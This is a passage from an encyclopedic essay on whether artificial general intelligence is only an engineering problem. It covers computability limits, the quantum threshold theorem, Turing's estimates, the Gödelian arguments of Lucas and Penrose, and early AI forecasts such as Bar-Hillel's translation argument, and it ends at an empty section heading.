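# Is AGI only an engineering problem? The claim and its critics from Turing to 2026

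## What separates an engineering problem from a fundamental obstacle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human competence across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have disagreed about what stands between existing computers and such a machine since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing published his paper on machine intelligence. The engineering claim is that researchers already have the ideas they need, and what remains is to build, enlarge and combine systems. Its opponents believe there is a fundamental obstacle, meaning a barrier that more money, labour or hardware alone cannot remove. Some of them have a mathematical obstacle in mind, such as a proof that no machine can do a certain task. Others think the obstacle is conceptual, meaning that builders will not know what to build until someone finds a missing idea or theory.

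Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and applies tests that psychologists use on people. The language models GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored 27 and 57 percent. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead measures how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that such definitions measure different quantities, so the same system can pass one and fail another. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, suggested that people may later date the creation of AGI to about the time of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's benchmark, cautioned that even a score at or near the maximum does not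 prove AGI, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

A definition can also create an obstacle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that any definition which claims true generality conflicts with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning or search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem does not rule out a machine that only has to match people, since people do not excel at every possible problem either. But people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that, according to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human level" has no fixed reference point, and no advance in engineering would supply one.

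### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that AGI is only an engineering problem usually runs three claims together:

- **Possibility:** a machine with AGI could exist.
- **Known ideas:** researchers already have every idea they need to build it.
- **Resources:** the builders lack only money, hardware, data and the labour of integration.

A problem can be solvable even though nobody yet has the ideas needed to solve it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives an example from the history of neural networks. Researchers had a rule for training networks with a single layer. They knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems, but they had no procedure for training them. Multilayer networks became practical only with backpropagation, which corrects each connection in proportion to its contribution to the error. Roitblat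 argues that AGI may likewise be achievable, but only through discoveries that nobody has made and that are very hard to predict. An argument that a machine could do what the brain does, because the brain is a physical object, does not refute this position, since it supports only the possibility of AGI.

Knowing how to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee that enough resources can be found to solve it. There is a simple method for playing perfect chess, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards to find the best move, but no computer that anyone could build would finish the job. So when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, he was claiming that the ideas were known, which left open what resources it would take.

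### Kinds of obstacle

The possible obstacles differ in what it would take to remove them. The table puts the most severe at the top.

| Obstacle | What it means | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop | Nothing; the builders must settle for an easier task |
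| Intractable | A procedure exists, but its cost grows too fast to pay | Perfect play in chess-like games on ever larger boards | An approximate or narrower task |
| No obtainable model | Nobody can write down, or learn from data, a good enough description of the process | The weather on a given day next year | A coarser task, such as predicting averages |
| Missing concept | Nobody has the idea on which a solution depends | Training multilayer networks before backpropagation | A discovery |
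| Missing know-how | The idea exists, but nobody can yet carry it out reliably | Making the low-noise parts that a quantum computer needs | Trial, practice and better tools |
| Missing resources | The builders know what to do and cannot yet pay for it | A second copy of a working data centre | Money and labour |

The top three rows are mathematical obstacles, and a missing concept is a conceptual one. The engineering claim means that only know-how and resources are missing.

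A task is computable if some finite list of rules leads to the right answer for every input, however long the work takes. In 1936 Turing made this definition precise with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, under a fixed table of instructions. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition by another route. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions cover everything a person could work out by following rules with pencil and paper. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "following rules" is an informal notion. Some tasks are not computable, such as determining, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops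 when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The Church-Turing thesis concerns only rule-following. It is a separate and stronger claim that a computer could also imitate every physical process, including the brain. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) still lists as an open question whether the goals of AGI are achievable within Turing's formalism.

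Many computable tasks are still out of reach in practice. If the work doubles with each added element, a task with 100 elements takes about 10^30 steps, and a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need some 40,000 years. Ten more elements multiply the time by about a thousand, so spending more on hardware helps very little. The logician Yuri Gurevich recalls that in the 1960s people took "decidable" (computable, for yes-or-no questions) to mean feasible and "undecidable" to mean hopeless in practice, a view he calls naive in a comment quoted in the mathematician Gil Kalai's *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026). Alfred Tarski proved that a procedure exists for settling statements in the theory of the real numbers, but the result has almost no practical use. Fairly simple tools do well at determining whether C programs will stop, although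 no tool can do it for every program. Impossibility proofs usually concern getting a correct answer in every case, which people manage without. Such a proof therefore bears on AGI only if AGI needs to do the task exactly as the proof describes it.

### A well-supported engineering claim: the quantum threshold theorem

The claim that building a quantum computer is an engineering problem has a proof behind it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems such as single atoms that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Contact with the surroundings disturbs the qubits and causes errors, which accumulate until they ruin the computation. For ordinary computers, John von Neumann had shown by 1956 how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. Some scientists argued that nothing similar could work for qubits, because their states vary continuously and quantum mechanics forbids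 copying an unknown state. They lacked the concept of a quantum error-correcting code, which spreads the information of one qubit over several so that a correction step can repair errors. Peter Shor then found a scheme for reducing the damage, and others soon showed that good codes of this kind exist.

Error-correcting codes alone were not enough, because errors spread during a computation and the correction steps are themselves faulty. The threshold theorem deals with both problems. In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, Aharonov and Ben-Or proved that engineers can make a computation of any length reliable if the error rate of the components is below a fixed value. The overhead in space and time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

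The method is to replace each qubit with a block of qubits and each operation with a procedure on blocks, and to correct errors after every procedure. In the simplest case the code repairs one error per block. A block then fails only when two faults coincide, so an error rate p becomes roughly cp², where c counts the pairs of places at which two faults can do damage. This is an improvement whenever p is below 1/c. Encoding the blocks in larger blocks repeats the gain, and after r levels the error rate is

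p_r = (1/c)(cp)^(2^r).

If c is one million, the threshold is one in a million, the figure Aharonov and Ben-Or calculated for the best case. Components that fail once in ten million steps give an error rate of 10^-8 after one level, 10^-10 after two and 10^-14 after three. With components that fail once in 100,000 steps, the error rate rises with every level. The proof also assumes that faults in different places and at different times are independent, or that any correlation between them decays exponentially with distance and time.

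Kalai has questioned that assumption for two decades. In *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (2018) he disputed the common belief that more effort can push the noise as close to zero as engineers want. His 2006 conjecture concerns entangled qubits, which cannot be fully described separately. Suppose that engineers entangle qubits 1 and 3 indirectly, by linking each to qubit 2, and that each linking operation scrambles its pair with probability t. In the usual noise model, both operations must fail to scramble both 1 and 3, which has probability t². With t at 0.5 percent, that is one case in 40,000. Kalai conjectures that on any physical device the joint error stays comparable to t, however the engineers produce the entanglement. If so, errors would affect many qubits at once, but the codes work only if few qubits in a block have errors.

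He suggests that what experimenters regard as engineering difficulties may reflect an inherent obstruction, though he does not expect a theorem that rules quantum computers out. If he is right, experimenters would at first see only a series of ordinary technical problems.

Experimenters can now check whether real machines are below the threshold. The size of a code is described by its distance d, and in theory the error rate of the encoded qubit is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. Each increase of d by two should therefore divide the errors by Λ = p_th/p, and a Λ above 1 means that the hardware is below the threshold. The survey *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025) records a 101-qubit code of distance 7 with a Λ of 2.14, which preserved information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit. *Architectural mechanisms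 of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports the same Λ for neutral atoms, between distances 3 and 5 in a test of four correction rounds. The strongest result comes from the company Quantinuum, which stored information in trapped ions. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates per round of 5.5 × 10^-4 at distance 3, 3.8 × 10^-5 at distance 5 and 5 × 10^-6 at distance 7, a Λ of about 12. The distance-7 rate is based on three failures in 29,000 runs.

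These results count against a broader argument in Kalai's *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), which places the achievable noise level above the level that good error correction requires. They do not settle his conjecture, because Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlation between errors in rounds far apart in time, whereas Kalai predicts errors that hit many qubits in the same round. If such errors were frequent, they should stop larger codes from helping, but larger codes have helped up to distance 7. A direct test needs only three or four qubits, but Kalai acknowledges that few experimenters think it worth their time.

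### What the counterpart for AGI would be

A comparable theorem for AGI would specify a quantity that engineers can measure on present systems and a threshold for it. It would prove that any system past that threshold can grow, with stated resources, into one that matches people across most cognitive tasks. AGI research has no accepted result of this kind. The closest are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computing power. But they summarise past measurements, and no proof links a given error to human competence. Roitblat adds that nobody has a quantitative way to estimate how close a system is to general intelligence, or a plausible theory of what general intelligence is.

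That gap weakens the support for the engineering claim but does not refute it, since steam engines worked for about a century before Sadi Carnot described the limits on their efficiency. The gap also makes the dispute harder for both sides to settle. Kalai wrote in *Quantum Computers* (2009) that if quantum computers prove impossible, understanding which assumptions of the threshold theorem fail will be a first-rate achievement. Someone who doubts that AGI is only engineering has no such list of assumptions to test.

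### What the phrase implies about time

People who call AGI an engineering problem are usually also making a forecast. They reason that hard engineering problems yield to effort, so more people and money will bring AGI sooner, while nobody can schedule a discovery. Roitblat agrees about discovery, and thinks progress may appear to stall until some new invention, after which only a small step might remain.

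The forecast about engineering holds up less well for the quantum computer. Aharonov and Ben-Or produced the first version of their proof, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, in November 1996. Experimenters took almost three decades to build encoded memories that improved as the theory predicts. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues still described their error rates as approaching those needed for a computation of about a million operations. Their machine had too few qubits to test operations between two encoded qubits at distance 7.

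Better hardware was also only part of what closed the gap. The 101-qubit code still makes an error about once in 700 cycles after correction, so its components must be far noisier than one fault in a million. They meet the condition because theorists found codes with much higher thresholds, a search that Aharonov and Ben-Or had hoped to encourage in 1996. Even a project backed by a proof therefore needed new ideas as well as better parts, and nobody in 1996 could have said how long either would take.

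## 1950 to the 1990s: Turing's estimate and the argument from Gödel's theorem

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains an early version of the engineering claim. Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is less demanding than AGI, since a program could pass for a person in a short conversation and still be unable to do most of a person's work. But Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

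### Turing's estimate

Turing described the problem as "mainly one of programming". By "engineering" he meant hardware, and he thought it unlikely that hardware would fall short. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower end and guessed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 binary digits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, or about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells were already about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves.

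Somebody then had to fill the storage. Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

The total reaches 10^9 only if everyone works at least 333 days a year. At 250 days a year the same team would need about 67 years.

Turing stated one assumption, that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket, but his estimate depends on several others. It treats all the storage as handwritten program and leaves none for working memory. It assumes that programmers write the billionth digit as fast as the first, although each new part has to work with all the earlier ones. It also assumes that the work can be divided freely among programmers, so that 3,000 of them could finish in a year.

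The most important assumption is that the programmers know what to write. Turing explains that to make a machine imitate a person carrying out a complex operation, a programmer asks the person how it is done and translates the answer into instructions. This works for long division, which people learn as explicit rules, but not for following a conversation, because people cannot state the rules they use. Turing agreed with his critics that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, but he replied that human behaviour may still obey laws of nature that nobody has written down. That reply defends the possibility of a thinking machine, but the sixty programmers would still not know what to write.

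### The child machine

Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the starting program would be fairly easy to write. Education would supply the rest, with about as much effort as a human child requires. This approach also avoids the problem of unstated rules, since a teacher can correct a pupil's sentence without being able to state the grammar. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine.

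Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. Turing saw that these signals convey little information, because the amount that reaches the machine cannot exceed the number of signals. If each signal carries one binary digit, a billion digits would take almost 32 years at one signal per second, day and night. He therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a symbolic language as well. He had taught one experimental child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

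The builders of a child machine would not need to know the rules of adult thought, but they would need a starting program that could learn them, and Turing did not have one. He expected to find it by building a child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could choose a suitable change. His plan therefore left a conceptual problem unsolved. He expected experiments to solve it but did not estimate how many would be needed.

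Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the imitation game. His friend Robin Gandy, also a logician, described the paper as propaganda more than philosophy, according to the summary of a reprint, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*. By about 2000, ordinary personal computers had the memory Turing had specified, but no program played the game as well as he had forecast.

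### Gödel's theorem

Turing devotes much of his paper to answering objections, including a mathematical one based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a list of axioms and a set of rules for deriving formulas from them, specified exactly enough that a machine could check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

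Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For a system F, he then constructed a sentence G(F) that is equivalent to the statement "no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F". If F proved G(F), some number would be the code of that proof. F could verify this by calculation, and would therefore also prove the negation of G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true, because it is equivalent to the statement that no such proof exists.

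The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F. If Con(F) stands for the statement that F is consistent, F can prove

Con(F) → G(F).

If F could also prove Con(F), it would prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

These results apply to computers because any program that generates theorems corresponds to a formal system, and vice versa. Turing preferred his own result, that no program can tell for every program whether it will stop. By the same reasoning, for every machine that plays the game, there is some yes-or-no question it answers wrongly or not at all.

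### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem refutes the view that minds are machines. As Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presented it, the argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
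3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The person can do something that the machine cannot do, and so is not that machine.
5. The same holds for any other machine that anyone proposes.

Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. A programmer could add a rule that produces an endless series of Gödel sentences, but the rule is itself finite, so the new system still has a sentence it cannot prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine and he then looks for a sentence it cannot prove.

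Turing had answered an argument of this kind in advance. He pointed out that the theorem limits machines, but nobody has proved that people are free of the same limit. People often give wrong answers too. And a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them, since another machine may answer correctly. Lucas replied that he was claiming only that no single machine is the same as a mind, not that people are superior, and that one difference, however trivial, is enough to show this. His reply answers the point about other machines but not Turing's main objection, because there is no difference unless people can do what step 3 requires.

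Step 1 is also open to question. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine in working order reaches a false result, for example by generalising from experience. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method applies to it. But the method needs a procedure that lists the statements the system accepts, and those statements must be consistent. The statements the machine has ever asserted may contradict one another, and there may be no procedure that lists only the ones it will never withdraw. The argument, at least in Lucas's form, therefore does not apply to a machine that revises what it accepts.

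### Whether people know that they are consistent

When Lucas first tried the argument on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Putnam objected that nobody can know that G(F) is true without knowing that F is consistent. Most later criticism develops this point. Gödel's reasoning shows a person only that Con(F) → G(F), which the machine can also prove. Any advantage the person has must come from knowing that F is consistent.

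Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But the F in the argument is supposed to capture everything a person can work out. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) observes that F might be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to think people can determine the consistency of every system they meet. Putnam later argued similarly that if the program is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, nobody can see that it is consistent, even if it is.

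Lucas tried to avoid inspecting F at all. He argued that people know they are consistent, so an accurate model of a person must be consistent too. Putnam suggested that people might instead be inconsistent machines. Lucas had a good reply to the crude version of this suggestion. Anything follows from a contradiction in an ordinary formal system, but people are not prepared to assert just anything. When they notice that they have contradicted themselves, they treat it as a mistake and withdraw one side. Lucas added that people can in a sense decide to be consistent, by resolving to remove any contradiction that appears.

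That resolution covers only the contradictions somebody finds. Con(F) is a statement about infinitely many possible proofs, including those nobody will ever write down. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was rooted in common-sense ways of thinking and turned out to be inconsistent, even though its users also intended to avoid contradictions. His defence makes it plausible that people try to be consistent, but step 3 requires them to know that they have succeeded.

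### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded, more carefully than Lucas, that mathematicians do not discover truths by an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. This conclusion still allows people to be computers if their algorithm is unsound, or if it is sound but they cannot establish that it is.

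Gödel had stopped at a similar point in a 1951 lecture. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, quotes this as the more cautious view. Feferman criticizes Penrose's argument even though he too considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He agrees with Penrose that mathematicians do not find proofs by checking every possibility. But he separates how they think from whether a machine could represent the results, and he says the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his own conviction. He also corrects a series of logical slips in *Shadows of the Mind*, though he did not think they affected its main case.

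In his reply to nine commentators, Penrose (1996) conceded that an unknowable or unsound algorithm is logically possible, but argued that neither is plausible. He had claimed in the book that if an algorithm captured mathematical reasoning, people could break it down into axioms and rules and recognise each as valid. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a neat list of axioms. Logicians can convert any program that accepts statements into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original program.

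Penrose also appealed to evolution. He argued that an algorithm for mathematical understanding would have to cope with mathematics beyond standard set theory, a skill that gave our remote ancestors no advantage. He thinks that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. This is a reasonable account of how mathematical ability arose, but it does not show that the general capacity is beyond computation. He also argued that even if a robot's final program were unimaginably complicated, the methods that produced it would be knowable. They may be, but knowing them does not guarantee that all the robot's conclusions are true.

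Penrose replied to the objection about human error that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He warned that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. A result that Feferman reports for another purpose makes this less alarming. Apparently all the mathematics that scientists apply fits into a system that logicians can reduce to basic arithmetic, so an undiscovered contradiction in the most abstract parts of set theory would leave that mathematics intact.

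*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers stronger and most other commentators overlooked. It does not require anyone to examine F. Suppose that F captures all my methods of proof, or "I am F" for short. I trust my methods, so I conclude that F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound and G(F′) is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′). But I have just reached G(F′) using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains. The assumption must therefore be false.

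Chalmers locates the fault in the sentence "I trust my methods". Using an idea that he credits to Daryl McCullough, he shows that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction without any assumption about computers. Take any system, human or not, that can do arithmetic. Suppose that it knows what it believes, knows that it accepts what follows from its beliefs, and is certain that it does not believe a contradiction. By Gödel's method, construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system does not believe G. Then:

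1. If the system believed G, it would also believe "I believe G", because it knows its own beliefs.
2. It would also believe "I do not believe G", because that follows from G.
3. Believing G would therefore mean believing a contradiction.
4. The system can work this out, and it is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe G.
5. That conclusion is equivalent to G. The system now believes G, and so believes a contradiction.

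The contradiction arises whether or not the system is a computer, so Penrose cannot use a similar contradiction to prove that people are not computers. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot be completely certain that they are.

Penrose's answer was to restrict what the system may assert. He considered only statements that a particular computation never stops, a class that includes G(F). A system that asserted such a statement exactly when it was true could accept, without asserting it, that all its assertions are true. This would not lead to contradiction, because the sentence G in Chalmers's derivation is outside the class. But as Penrose acknowledges, such a system could not be a computer, because no computer could identify all the true statements of this kind. Even under the restriction, a computer that used its own soundness as a premise could derive G(F) and would thereby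 become inconsistent. To conclude that people are not computers, Penrose still has to assume that people can safely use their own soundness as a premise, which his critics doubt.

### What the argument would rule out

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that the argument, if it worked, would refute strong artificial intelligence by showing that nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. That is a much stricter condition than matching human competence across most tasks. Lucas accepted that engineers could one day build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines would do some of these things better than people. He denied only that one machine could simulate every piece, and he called the question on which machines fail niggling, even trivial. His argument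 therefore doesn't rule out machines that do accounts, write software or diagnose illnesses as well as an employer needs.

Lucas even allowed that a sufficiently complex construction of valves and relays might stop being predictable from its parts and begin to have a mind of its own. He wrote that it would then no longer count as a machine for the purposes of the discussion. In that case, his conclusion would affect what people should call the device but would not rule out building it.

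Penrose also made a claim with more practical consequences, that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases eventually be found out under sensitive enough questioning. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could keep up an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation. Gödel's theorem does not establish either claim. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had objected that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose replied that a conversation branches with every question, so a store of prepared answers to every branch would have to be exponentially large. That is a strong objection to prepared answers, but a program can also compute its answers as it goes, as chess programs do. Language models now converse fluently, which counts against his expectation about dialogue. His broader prediction is harder to test because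 it does not specify how long or how sensitive the questioning must be.

Penrose also thought that human understanding has a physical basis. He expected physicists to discover a theory of processes that computers cannot simulate, and he believed that the brain uses those processes. A device that used them too might also understand. So even on his view, the obstacle to AGI is conceptual, because its builders need a theory that has not been discovered, although he argued for this obstacle from a mathematical theorem.

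## 1955 to 1973: the first programs and the first claimed limits

The field of artificial intelligence takes its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in that time.

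Like Turing five years earlier, McCarthy and colleagues did not think hardware was the main difficulty. They wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". The rest of the proposal describes missing ideas, even though this sounds like a claim about engineering. The project rested on a conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but nobody had such a description. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, and admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. They also wrote that networks of artificial neurons needed more theoretical work.

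### Forecasts with dates

Two years later, Simon and Newell made the best-known early forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Herbert Simon delivered as a banquet speech in November 1957. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

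The forecasts rested mainly on two programs that Simon and Allen Newell had written with J. C. Shaw. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try first. The second played chess, and the three men described it in print before they had finished debugging it. They wrote in 1958 that reaching the problem-solving power they needed would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs.

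The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked this evidence. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had recruited him to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. The logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics, so the Logic Theorist's results were weak evidence that heuristics were essential. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300.

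According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell also admitted in the speech that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. Composing music and explaining human behaviour are not well-structured problems.

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 before a move. The chess forecast thus came true mostly through large-scale search, which the early programs had not been meant to demonstrate. In 1996, a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.

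Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, made a broader forecast in his textbook on the theory of computation, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967). He was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Most of the book concerns what idealised machines can and cannot compute. That theory supports the possibility of AGI, but it provides no way to estimate how long the work will take.

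### "The box was in the pen"

Machine translation had attracted more money than most of this research, but Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of its pioneers, decided that its main goal was unattainable. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. Early progress had made many of them feel that a working system was close, but they had solved only the simplest problems. Bar-Hillel believed he could almost prove that nobody would ever build a fully automatic system as good as an experienced translator.

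In an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tells of a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator may need a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could choose correctly, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. He argued as follows:

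1. Readers choose the playpen because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
2. This is knowledge about the world, which dictionaries and translation programs do not contain.
3. Other sentences depend on other facts, so the machine would need a universal encyclopedia.
4. People know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.
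5. The idea of supplying a machine with all this knowledge is therefore a fantasy.

The fourth step does not establish the mathematical obstacle it suggests, because all the facts about the chairs follow from one number and the rules of arithmetic, which fit into a very small program. Bar-Hillel recognised that people infer such facts instead of storing them, and that a machine might make the same inferences. But he saw no serious scheme for getting a machine to make them when a person would. That is a conceptual obstacle, closely related to what researchers later called the frame problem.

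He also rejected the hope that more context would solve the problem. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, suggested that a reader can determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by seeing enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text.

Partial success could be misleading too. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain. The job looks almost finished, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort already made, and a few percent never to be solved. He wanted machines to work with human editors. He also warned against programs that always print the most likely rendering, because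 the text would read so smoothly that readers would not notice the mistakes.

Masterman (1959) responded to the pen example by defending a lower goal, translation that was fully automatic and "reasonably idiomatic". She proposed to extract the common features of Bar-Hillel's problem sentences and deal with those. The approach that eventually worked used programs that learn from large amounts of ordinary text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) accepts that nobody could supply enough knowledge by hand and proposes such programs instead. They can learn which words tend to accompany each sense of "pen", and so pick up traces of facts that nobody entered.

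This took a long time to work well. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 1,200 test items, each with a source sentence and two contrasting translations, where only common sense could identify the right one. Neural translation systems chose correctly 60.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Farrell tried the original example in Italian in *You, human* (2024). GPT-4 chose the word for a writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell, a professional translator, still sides with Bar-Hillel because he thinks these systems track only the surrounding words and have no idea of size. But Farrell's objection is about how the systems reach the answer, whereas Bar-Hillel had said that no program could reach it except by an arbitrary trick.

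Larger comparisons are more informative than one famous sentence, which may well appear in training data. The annual Conference on Machine Translation grades human translations alongside machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that in the campaigns of 2022 and 2023 where annotators marked individual errors, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first in none of three. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, chose harder texts, but the human translation was still in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terminology and grammatical gender.

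These tests compare machines with particular commissioned translations, some with many errors, and not with the best work a person could do. But in his survey, Bar-Hillel used the standard of an average qualified translator and allowed for mistakes. By that standard, his near-proof was wrong for at least several language pairs, though his diagnosis was correct for programs whose knowledge people must write down.

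### The first-step fallacy

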